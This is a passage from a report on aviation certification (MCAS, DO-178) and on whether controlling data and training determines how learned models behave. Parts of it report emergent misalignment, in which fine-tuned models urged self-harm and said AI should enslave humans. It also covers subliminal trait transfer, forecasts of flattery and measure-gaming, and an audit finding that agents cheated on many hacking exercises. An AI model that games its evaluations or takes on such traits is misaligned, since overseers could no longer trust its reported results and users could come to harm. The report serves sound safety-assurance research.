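The first three rows describe how Boeing designed MCAS, and nothing in the FAA's account suggests that a programmer departed from that design. Yet the US House Transportation Committee, which investigated the accidents, headed one section of its final report "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements". Both can be true because requirements exist at several levels. A manufacturer might require that a new function not make the aircraft harder to control, and also specify exactly when that function moves the stabiliser. Code can follow the exact rule and still violate the general requirement.

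The sensor alert differs because Boeing intended it to work on every aircraft. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) attributes the problem to a software bug and adds that Lion Air, whose aircraft crashed near Jakarta, had not bought the optional display. Even here, the mistake may have originated in the requirements for the display software rather than in its code.

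### How the requirements for MCAS went wrong

The most detailed official account of the certification is *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by JATR, a review team with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. JATR found that Boeing had analysed the failures of MCAS using Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. During flight tests Boeing added values for low speeds in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. JATR found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case. It also concluded that repeated false activations were no worse than a single one, because the crew would correct the stabiliser each time.

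Boeing's assessors had graded a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", according to The Daily Herald's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system*. This grade allowed Boeing to use a single sensor and omit two more-detailed analyses of how the system could fail. The grade depended on assumptions about pilots, including that they would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the assumptions about the crew's response were incorrect and inconsistent with the grade. The investigators also blamed factors other than the design. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that they listed nine contributing factors, and the FAA's summary describes a replacement sensor that a repairer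 had calibrated wrongly.

Defenders of DO-178 can fairly say that it was not meant to address any of this. It starts from the system requirements, and a stricter assurance level would not have corrected them. Level A tests would have confirmed that MCAS waited five seconds and then moved the stabiliser again, as specified.

But the work that produced those requirements also had a process standard, ARP4754A, the industry's guideline for developing aircraft and their systems. Boeing had chosen to meet its objectives, yet JATR found numerous instances in which Boeing's process fell short of them. Some requirements lacked traceability, and engineers recorded assumptions in separate documents, with no obvious step for checking whether the assumptions still held after a design change. The 737 MAX is therefore poor evidence of what ARP4754A achieves when developers follow it, but much better evidence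 that a company can depart from the process it declares.

JATR also concluded that complying with every regulation and standard does not necessarily make an aircraft safe, because they are less likely to address every scenario as systems become more complex and interact in unforeseen ways.

### Wrong requirements, correct code

Rushby had already noticed this pattern in less serious events. He wrote that essentially all known failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. His evidence was incident reports and anecdotes, because companies do not publish their internal data. Still, programmers make mistakes constantly, and if many dangerous ones had survived into service, investigators should have found some of them. DO-178's reviews and tests probably catch most of them, as Rushby believes, though at what he calls great cost.

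He places the weakness in the step from system requirements to software requirements. DO-178B's objectives for that step require the two sets of requirements to agree, but agreement doesn't establish that the result is safe. He proposes extending safety analysis into the software requirements, using automated tools that can explore far more combinations of events than a human reviewer can.

MCAS is a worse case of this pattern because the mistake was in the function's intended design. Whether it ended the clean record that Rushby described depends on how "error" is defined. The code apparently did what Boeing specified, but Rushby judges a program's perfection against what its requirements should have been. By that standard, MCAS was imperfect and failed catastrophically.

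### Rushby's estimate for Level A

Aircraft certification assumes that imperfect software will fail, so the Level A target allows only about a one-in-a-billion chance of a dangerous fault. A billion hours without a crash caused by software might seem to support that figure.

Rushby is sceptical because software had contributed to several incidents short of a crash, including one in 2008 when an Airbus A330 pitched in flight, seriously injuring people. The programs involved had flown far fewer than a billion hours. He therefore suggests the real failure rate may be around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse.

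He then estimates how much of that performance is due to testing, for which developers claim no credit. Rushby considers it plausible that tests of the software, the systems and the whole aircraft limit the failure rate of an imperfect program to 10⁻³. Dividing the overall rate by this limit gives the chance of imperfection:

P(imperfect) ≈ 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

On these figures, Level A may leave about a one-in-10,000 chance of a dangerous fault. That is 100,000 times what the target seems to allow, though it could still meet the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable".

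The calculation is very sensitive to the figure for testing. If imperfect programs fail less often than Rushby supposes, more programs must be imperfect to produce the same overall failure rate. A program that failed once in a thousand hours would fail about 300 times a year in a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, and its operators would notice within days. Faults that stay hidden for years must therefore cause failures much less often. If imperfect programs fail once in a million hours, the same division gives a one-in-ten chance that a program is imperfect.

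A rough count of programs also suggests that one in 10,000 is too optimistic. Rushby cites events on four types of aircraft, the Boeing 777, Boeing 747, Airbus A330 and Airbus A340. If each involved a different Level A program, then four such programs were imperfect. At a rate of one in 10,000, that would imply about 40,000 Level A programs in service, which seems far too many.

A high chance of imperfection would not mean that flying is dangerous. A fault that causes a failure once in a million hours may never bring down an aircraft if a backup system or the crew can take over. In that case, much of the safety record would be due to testing, backup systems and pilots.

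The uncertainty can also lead engineers to try to improve the wrong part of a system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gives an example in which a program and a mechanical device back each other up, in a system that also depends on a third component. The device has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third component 10⁻⁵. Engineers often enter an implausibly low figure for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, so the third component looks like the weakest point. If they could justify only 10⁻² for the software, the pair would have a combined rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of the third component.

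### The C-130J study

The best-known attempt to compare code at different assurance levels was made in the 1990s, when Britain's Ministry of Defence was buying the Lockheed C-130J, a transport aircraft with many safety-critical programs. Granville and Harrison (1998) describe a detailed assessment in which outside engineers used static analysis to look for faults. Two firms, Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems, each assessed about half of the Level A and B software.

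In 2003, Andy German published the results of an analysis that counted anomalies, meaning anything the analysts thought was wrong. A program in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for rigorous checking, had four anomalies per thousand lines. The worst program, written in C, had 500 per thousand. About 1 percent of the anomalies had implications for safety. German found no significant difference between the rates at Level A and Level B. Since MC/DC is the main extra test at Level A, the comparison suggested that MC/DC achieved little.

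Daniels (2019) disputed this reading in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a discussion among safety engineers. He had led one of the teams at Lloyd's Register, and he wrote that most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B's verification process when they analysed it. The anomalies also ranged from defects that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents.

If Daniels is right, the comparison provides almost no evidence about MC/DC, because most of the programs had not reached that stage. German also reported surprising amounts of dead code at both levels, which would be less surprising if the developers had not yet measured coverage. The National Research Council had cited an earlier paper by German and Gavin Mooney, apparently based on the same work, to argue that certified software contained serious defects. Daniels's account greatly weakens that argument.

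His account also has limits, since he was recalling work done more than twenty years earlier and had quoted German's comparison of the two levels in 2014 without objecting to it. Daniels acknowledges, too, that some of the programs may have completed verification. The data may still support a comparison between programming languages, but it can't show how well DO-178B works.

The story of the worst C program is more useful than its anomaly rate, because the certification process kept that program off the aircraft. Daniels analysed it himself and found that the design did not match the requirements and the code did not match the design. The supplier had never developed safety-critical software before, and a single contractor had written the code. The engineer who reviewed it for certification rejected it, and another company supplied a replacement.

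### Finding out whether MC/DC works

Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, report that opinions differ on how effective MC/DC is and that there is little public data. The National Research Council cited a survey in which most respondents said that MC/DC testing rarely or never revealed errors. But Graydon and Holloway warn that surveys record what engineers believe about MC/DC, which may differ from what it achieves.

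Researchers could plant known faults in a program and count how many each kind of test finds. A fair trial of MC/DC would use it as aviation does, with tests written from the requirements. If a tool generated the tests directly from the code, the experiment would show how thoroughly they exercised the program but miss the pressure that the MC/DC rule puts on developers to write detailed requirements. Graydon and Holloway make a similar point about standards in general, that the value of one technique may depend on which others developers use with it.

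Daniels proposed a broader experiment in 2014. One team would verify existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to Level D. Another team would verify the same software to Level C, then do the additional work for Levels B and A. Researchers could then compare the defects found at each level with the effort spent. This would measure how well DO-178B finds mistakes in finished code, but not how well it prevents them, because OpenSSL was not written to meet the standard.

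### Why the safety record is not enough

Ashmore takes the large amount of safety-critical software in use to show that process-based methods work. Graydon and Holloway find such arguments unconvincing, because careful developers might both follow the standard and build safe software without one causing the other. Several participants in the 2014 workshop behind their paper thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe systems without the standards.

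Rushby lists several other possible causes. Investigators study every accident and incident, and their lessons influence later designs. Passenger aircraft are fundamentally similar, and major changes come 10 or 20 years apart. Relatively few companies develop aircraft systems, most have long experience, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus have traditionally worked closely with suppliers. Rushby worried that the industry was weakening some of these protections by outsourcing software to companies without the same safety culture. If the protections matter more than DO-178 does, a company could satisfy every objective in the standard and still produce less safe software than its predecessors did.

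Nobody has measured the relationship between compliance and safety well enough to separate these causes. Serious failures are so rare that many types of system have too little operating time to reveal a difference. Developers have used several versions of the standards, and some assessors may be more lenient than others. Companies hold most of the relevant records and may not release them, for fear of helping competitors or encouraging lawsuits. Even defect counts can mislead, because one company may record every mistake while another records only those found after the first round of tests.

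Graydon and Holloway argue that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works amounts to an experiment, and that the experiment is unlikely to produce an answer without careful data collection. They do not conclude that the standards fail. Daniels feared that companies wanting to save money might persuade regulators to drop objectives that seem unnecessary, and that if nobody knows why DO-178B works, they could drop one that matters.

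### Which effects could carry over to AI

People mean different things when they say a standard works, which is part of the difficulty. Graydon and Holloway describe four meanings, which have different implications for learned models.

The most ambitious meaning is that a standard limits the uncertainty about a system's safety or correctness. In this view, each objective catches some faults that the others miss, and together they reduce the risk until a certifier can judge it acceptable. This meaning is the most relevant to approving an aircraft, but Graydon and Holloway think too little is known to say whether any standard meets it. It is also the hardest to extend to AI, because DO-178 appears to be best at making code match written requirements, and a neural network's weights have no detailed requirements to match.

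A standard can also work by making particular mistakes less likely or easier to catch. This approach could apply directly to machine learning, because engineers already know some of the mistakes, such as putting pictures from one landing in both the training and test sets. But such rules can become obsolete. Graydon and Holloway cite a ban on most backward jumps in a program, which might have prevented errors in assembly language but does not suit most modern languages. DO-178B lasted almost two decades before DO-178C updated it. A standard for machine learning would probably need revising much more often as training methods change.

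The third possibility is that standards work through their effect on developers. Some developers learn good practice from the standard, and others never enter the market because they lack the skill or organisation to comply. If this is the main effect, Level A could be useful even if MC/DC catches few errors, because the difficulty of complying may keep out weak teams. A demanding standard could do the same for machine learning, provided that the skills needed to comply are also those needed to build a safe model. Otherwise, a company that keeps excellent records but has poor judgement about its data might pass.

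Finally, a standard can let certifiers insist on a safer design by refusing approval, even if its objectives are vague or incomplete. The rejection of the C-130J program shows how useful that power can be, but certifiers have to be able and willing to use it. JATR believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated it to a Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf. That unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers.

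More staff alone would not have been enough. The House Transportation Committee describes a separate dispute about whether fragments from a failed engine could cut the 737 MAX's rudder cable. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, recommended against finding that the design met the rules, but senior managers overruled them.

EASA and the FAA would have the same leverage over a runway detector, because a manufacturer needs their approval for the aircraft. Most developers of general-purpose models can release them without comparable approval. Leverage also depends on whether an assessor can tell if a system is acceptably safe. Daniels could reject the claimed quality of the worst C program by comparing its code with its design and its design with its requirements. For a learned model, an assessor would have to find the equivalent problem in the data or in the model's behaviour.

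## Whether controlling data and training controls what a model learns

An assessor who looks for a learned model's faults in its data and training records assumes that the data and training determine how the model behaves. Bad data can produce a bad model, but certifiers need to know whether a team that makes no mistakes in either the data or the training can count on getting the behaviour it wanted. Experiments have found that some behaviour follows closely from the data, while some depends on things a reviewer would struggle to see.

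### One data set, two rules

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes small models that learned to classify sequences of parentheses as true or false. Under one possible rule, a sequence is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. A stricter rule also requires the brackets to nest properly, so "(())" passes and "())(" fails. The models were trained on 200,000 sequences on which both rules agreed. On new sequences where the rules disagreed, some models followed the stricter rule every time and others never did. Checking every label in the training data would not have shown a reviewer which rule a model had learned.

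D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that large practical networks have the same problem. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Those models may behave quite differently on other kinds of data.

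One of their demonstrations is a forecast of an epidemic. In the early weeks almost everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

where β measures how fast an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts fix the difference but neither quantity by itself. Suppose the difference is 0.2. That fits a disease with a β of 1.2 that lasts one day, and it fits one with a β of 0.25 that lasts 20 days just as well. In the standard model, about 1.5 percent of the population would be infected at the peak of the one-day disease, and about 48 percent at the peak of the 20-day disease. More case counts from the same weeks wouldn't help, though a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

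D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a common image network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's arbitrary choices, such as its starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9 percent on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, they averaged 19.7 percent, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated pictures. Copies of a much larger network, first trained on some 300 million other pictures, did better overall but showed a similar jump in variation when the test pictures had less contrast.

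Their medical experiment is closer to the runway detector. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The networks' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration (how well stated confidence matches accuracy) on the four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one. A similar experiment with pictures of skin conditions gave weaker results. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of the extra variation.

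More recent work has found the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six training runs of a speech recogniser built on a language model. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection, where the run that had scored best on the first set scored worst. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that researchers in medical imaging need stronger evidence before declaring one model better than another, because a different seed might have reversed the result.

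### How much depends on the seed

The ImageNet figures also support the case for controlling data. All 50 networks had trouble with pixelated pictures, and their accuracy fell by an average of 56 points, compared with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pixelation therefore affected average accuracy far more than the seed did. The most likely reason for the shared fall is that the training pictures weren't pixelated, a gap that a reviewer could have found by comparing the data with the intended conditions of use.

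D'Amour and colleagues also tested the network on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. Two copies of the network gave different answers for about half of these pictures, compared with 16 percent on the ordinary test. Some of this disagreement arose because most of the answers were wrong, and two wrong answers can differ. Still, a certifier worried about rare failures should care more about disagreement on particular pictures than about the average score.

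These results affect how developers should do the retraining that EASA asks for. If a team retrains a runway detector twenty times and compares the scores on its ordinary test set, the detectors may look interchangeable when they are not. The comparison is informative only if the team also tests the detectors in conditions where they might perform differently, such as with a new camera or worn runway paint. Recording the seed lets the team reproduce a detector exactly, but it isn't evidence that the detector is one of the better ones.

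Retraining can also help locate the cause of a failure. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that the data encourages, and cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so a network could score well by detecting ink. Training on those pictures pushes every copy toward the same shortcut, and a reviewer looking through them has a fair chance of noticing it. If retrained copies all fail in the same way, the team should search the data for the cause. If only some of them fail, the data probably didn't determine which behavior the network would learn.

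In that case the team can often add data that distinguishes between the two rules. Training on a few thousand correctly labelled sequences like "())(" would push the bracket models strongly towards the nesting rule. But someone has to think of the second rule beforehand, which is easy with brackets and much harder with photographs.

### Narrow training with broad effects

With underspecification, the outcome changes from run to run. In other experiments, the outcome was fairly consistent but unexpected. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models that already behaved well, which means they trained them further on a smaller set of examples, in this case of insecure code. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*,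 a post by another research team, the models encouraged users to harm themselves and stated that AI should enslave humans. The effect was especially prominent in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Betley and colleagues surveyed experts before publishing, and the experts did not predict the result. This matters for process evidence because a review of training data relies on the reviewer's judgement of what the data will do. Code with security holes is plainly poor training material, but a reviewer would have expected it to make the model write careless code.

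Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer a partial explanation. They found that a model can learn the narrow bad habit on its own, but the broad version is more stable and more efficient, so training tends to find it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules to steer a model towards a better-behaved solution that fitted the training data equally well, but did not find a convincing one. They also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how it would answer them afterwards. Earlier training seems to make some results of fine-tuning more likely than others, and reviewing the fine-tuning examples won't reveal which.

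Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in several families of models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists studies that used bad advice, reinforcement learning, or even harmless data, and notes that the measured rate depends on the data set, the model and the training setup. Some of the rates are probably too high. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small model appeared misaligned after fine-tuning on benign data. Reading the answers directly showed that the usual scoring method had counted several kinds of response it shouldn't have.

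*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. This result is harder for supporters of data controls to answer than the original experiment. The code in that experiment was faulty, so they can reasonably reply that any competent review would have rejected it, and that the broad damage only shows that data errors matter more than people thought.

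### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a language model can acquire a trait from training data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the setup. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then have it produce something unrelated, such as continuations of lists of numbers. They fine-tune another model, the student, on these lists. The student sometimes acquires the obsession, and may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect!"

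This seems to be the worst possible case for a review of training data, because nobody could find cats by reading the numbers. But Cloud and colleagues found that the effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same initial weights, as *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) explains. The effect may also depend on how developers train the student, as the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

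This condition makes process evidence useful. A reviewer learns nothing from reading the lists, but a record of their origin would show that a model generated them, which model it was, and whether the student shares its starting weights. The record of origin that EASA asks for would therefore be more useful here than any inspection of the content.

### Removing knowledge by removing data

The best evidence that data controls can work comes from experiments in which developers left material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model would still learn biology that could help someone make a weapon if its training data contained very little of it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The models had the same design and amount of training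 but differed in how the researchers had filtered the data.

The filter flagged documents that contained two or more terms from a list of suspicious terms. The stricter version removed all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training set. A milder version used a small trained classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restore those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

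On questions that did not let a model compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not appear to decline. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. Because the researchers compared models trained with and without the removed documents, the experiment is good evidence that the data caused the difference.

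The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. The models were also small by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other teams' experiments with filtering out toxic text, in which the filtered models were sometimes easier to misuse than unfiltered ones. They suspect that developers can keep out precise facts because these come from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

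A model can keep a skill even after its developer removes related material from its training. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own results on a test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3.

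The cuts doubled the share of unsolved tasks from 9.5 to 19 percent, but they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was working hard to increase. The Kimi announcement also describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with a lot of additional training. If Moonshot made its cuts only in that later stage, the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about attacks. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models from scratch, and the knowledge they targeted was narrow enough to separate from the rest of biology.

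Filters also depend on people recognising what to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, and that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed absent from their training data.

Adding training data can change a model's tendencies where filtering has had limited success. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* summarises an experiment in which researchers added artificial documents about well-behaved AI partway through training. Misaligned behaviour fell from 45 to 9 percent, though 9 percent would still be far too high for any safety function.

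### Predicting behaviour from the data

If data determines a model's behaviour in a way people can understand, someone who reads the data should be able to predict that behaviour. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 language models, using 32 data sets in all, and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattering the user or gaming a measure of success. Some data sets were harmless, some contained a deliberate flaw that automatic monitors had missed, and some mixed bad examples into ordinary training data. Before seeing the trained model, a forecaster had to judge whether a given kind of misbehaviour would increase by a meaningful amount.

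Leading AI models did poorly when the researchers simply asked them for the probability that misbehaviour would increase. Such forecasts are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best of these models reached 0.653. Chen and colleagues did better with a system in which one AI model searched the data for corrupting patterns and another rated how strongly those patterns pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple formula combined the ratings with the model's behaviour before training and with how often that kind of misbehaviour had emerged in earlier runs. The system reached 0.801 on stronger models and new data sets that had not been used to fit the formula.

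This supports reviewing data. Chen and colleagues also found that the choice of data set explained more of the variation in results than the choice of model or the kind of misbehaviour did. The successful forecasts depended mainly on how broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour, which is roughly what one would expect from the work on emergent misalignment.

The forecasts are still too inaccurate to justify approving a model. When Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of cases with and without an increase in misbehaviour, the system classified about 70 percent correctly. In the original test set, misbehaviour increased in about 22 percent of cases. At that rate, if the system is equally accurate for both kinds of case, it would catch about 153 of the 220 increases in 1,000 cases and miss 67. It would also raise about 236 false alarms, so most of its warnings would be wrong.

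Chen and colleagues used the same ratings to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data. Models trained on the filtered data often chose fewer bad answers in multiple-choice tests, but the benefit was unclear in longer conversations. All the experiments used supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, so nobody knows how well the method would work with larger data sets or reinforcement learning.

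### Which errors the controls catch

The experiments suggest roughly which errors careful control of data and training can catch and which it tends to miss. The examples in the table are invented.

| Problem | Example for a runway detector | Would a review of data and training catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | A contractor's software shifted every outline to the left | Usually, if reviewers relabel a sample |
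| Leakage between training and test sets | Two cameras filmed the same landing, and each set has one of the films | Yes, if the records identify the landing |
| Missing condition | No picture shows a runway with snow on it | Yes, if somebody listed snow as a condition |
| Misleading association | All the pictures taken at dusk come from one airport | Sometimes, if reviewers suspect a connection |
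| Trait inherited from another model | An older detector produced the labels, along with its own mistakes | Often, from records of where the labels came from |
| Several rules that fit the data | Every runway in the data has both painted stripes and edge lights, and the detector relies only on the lights | Rarely, because no picture or label is wrong |
| Unexpected effect of further training | Extra pictures from one airport make the detector worse at another | No, although a test at the other airport might |

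A reviewer can check for the problems near the top of the table by making a specific comparison, such as a label with its picture or a list of conditions with the data. The problems further down can occur even when every record is correct, because they arise from how the training process responds to the data as a whole.

A simple formula shows what this means for a safety claim. The chance that a detector has a dangerous fault is

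P(fault) = P(fault if data flawed) × P(data flawed) + P(fault if data sound) × P(data sound)

Suppose that without controls, 30 percent of projects have seriously flawed data, and that a dangerous fault occurs in 80 percent of those projects and in 20 percent of the others. The overall chance of a dangerous fault is then 0.24 + 0.14, or 38 percent. Perfect control of the data would reduce it to 20 percent, but no further work on the data's correctness could lower it more, because the remaining faults occur even when the data is sound.

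These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones for any safety-critical system. Supporters and critics of learning assurance disagree largely about the last number, the chance of a dangerous fault when the data is sound. A good process is strong evidence if that chance is one in 10,000, but if it is one in five, the process rules out many mistakes and still leaves most of the safety claim unsupported. D'Amour and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the chance is tiny, but their experiments measured overall scores in unfamiliar conditions, which can't be converted into a probability of dangerous faults.

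### From language models to a runway detector

Much of the recent evidence comes from large language models, while the first release of ARP6983/ED-324 covers only supervised models with fixed weights. Some of the most alarming results have little bearing on such systems. Bad training data can give a language model a broad tendency to misbehave because the model has already learned from a vast range of human writing and can answer questions about anything. A runway detector only outputs the position of a runway. It can get that position wrong in unexpected ways, but bad training data can't give it a broad tendency to misbehave.

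Subliminal learning should also be rare in small systems. Engineers sometimes train a compact network to imitate a larger one so that it will fit on the aircraft's computer, but the two usually have different designs and so can't share starting weights. But a team that trains a new version of a detector on the outputs of the old one, starting from the same weights, would meet the condition for subliminal learning and should be more careful.

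Small models can still produce some surprises of this kind. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data to poisoned data can strengthen the poison's effect, both in language models and in a small image classifier. Reviewers can't always judge a batch of data by itself, because its effect may depend on what else is in the training set.

The favourable results don't apply directly to a runway detector either. O'Brien and colleagues kept facts out of a language model, but the makers of a runway detector mostly want to be sure that it has learned enough, and seldom need to prevent it from learning something. Chen and colleagues forecast flattery and similar faults. Forecasting missed runways would require a separate record of training runs and failures, which no aviation company has published.

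D'Amour and colleagues, by contrast, studied underspecification directly in supervised image networks whose weights no longer changed. Their eye-disease experiment resembles common industry practice, since they took a network already trained on ordinary photographs and trained it for a specialised task. Their findings apply more directly to a camera-based aircraft system than the other results that count against relying on process. Because the weights are frozen, every aircraft in the fleet carries the same network, so an unlucky training run would affect all of them in the same way.

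The problem shrinks when a training example lies near every input the network could receive, because two networks that both fit the data closely can then differ only slightly in their outputs. Collins's cruise-altitude adviser might come close to this coverage, in which case controlling the data could determine nearly everything its network learns. Camera pictures vary too much for such coverage, so the training process will always determine some of a runway detector's behaviour.

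## How far a trained model can be tested or verified directly

Certifiers rely on process evidence partly because they doubt that anyone can verify the product well enough. Butler and Finelli argued this for failure rates near one in a billion, and their arithmetic is still correct. But most proposed uses of learned models allow higher failure rates, and some models can be tested millions of times in a few days. Tools for proving properties of neural networks, and for finding out what their parts do, have also improved a lot. A certifier who can establish more about the trained model itself can rely less on the records of its training.

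### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a runway detector fails on any given approach with probability p. The chance that it gets through n independent approaches without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who has seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np must be about ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. With 95 percent confidence, then,

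p < 3/n

Ladkin and Littlewood's figure of 4.6 comes from the same calculation at 99 percent confidence.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a runway detector from Xwing, a company working on autonomous cargo aircraft. Their safety assessment puts the detector at Level C and allows it to fail to detect the runway on at most 1 approach in 10,000. Xwing's cargo airline was making about 400 flights a week. The table shows how long the airline would need to support various claims if each flight gave one recorded landing and the detector never failed.

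| Claimed limit on failures | Failure-free approaches needed | Time at 400 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7.5 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 17 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 144 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 144,000 years |

A small airline could gather enough evidence to support the Level C limit by recording its landings for a year and a half. A single failure would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the same claim would then need about 47,000 approaches.

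Durand and colleagues propose a shortcut in which an algorithm runs simulated approaches, concentrating on conditions near the suspected boundary between success and failure. It fits a smooth map of failures over distance and approach angle, and weights each part by how often aircraft will be there. In an example run they deliberately stopped early, the estimated failure rate was 5.8 in 1,000, or 58 times the limit. One remedy they suggest is to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, which would meet the limit in their example.

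This method takes far fewer trials because it assumes that failures follow a pattern. Neogi points out that engineers can learn a lot from a few samples of a physical part because physical behaviour varies smoothly, but limited testing of a learned component can't provide compelling evidence about all conditions. A map of the detector's performance by distance and angle won't show whether it fails on worn paint. The map is also based on simulated images, so Durand and colleagues want flight tests to validate the simulator.

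### When the formula fails

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, that somebody recognises every failure and that the model stays the same. Each assumption can be badly wrong without the test results looking unusual.

Nearly identical pictures from one landing don't count as independent trials. Xwing's final test set had 3,488 pictures from nine flights. If each flight included one landing, a perfect score would show with 95 percent confidence only that the detector fails on fewer than 28 percent of landings. (The exact formula gives 28 percent. The approximation 3/n works only when p is small.)

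A failure rate measured in testing may also not hold in service, because the conditions can differ. Suppose the detector fails on 1 in 100 landings in haze and never otherwise. If 1 percent of the test landings are hazy, its failure rate in testing is 1 in 10,000. If the aircraft then goes to a region where 10 percent of landings are hazy, the rate rises to 1 in 1,000. More testing under the original conditions would not have revealed this difference.

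Testers can check a runway detector's answers against surveyed coordinates. Failures are harder to recognise when a language model summarises a maintenance log or completes a programming task. If reviewers notice only half the failures, 30,000 trials with no observed failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

Evaluations of AI agents show how much reviewers can miss. Kouremetis audited 1,518 runs on hacking exercises one by one for *Every Model Cheats* (2026). Under the ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5 percent, but 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating, so models solved only 26.1 percent of the tasks legitimately. Kouremetis notes that the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3 percent of its records from a set of such exercises. The two cheating figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different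 models and one is a share of passes while the other is a share of all records. NIST also warns that its search method may miss cases.

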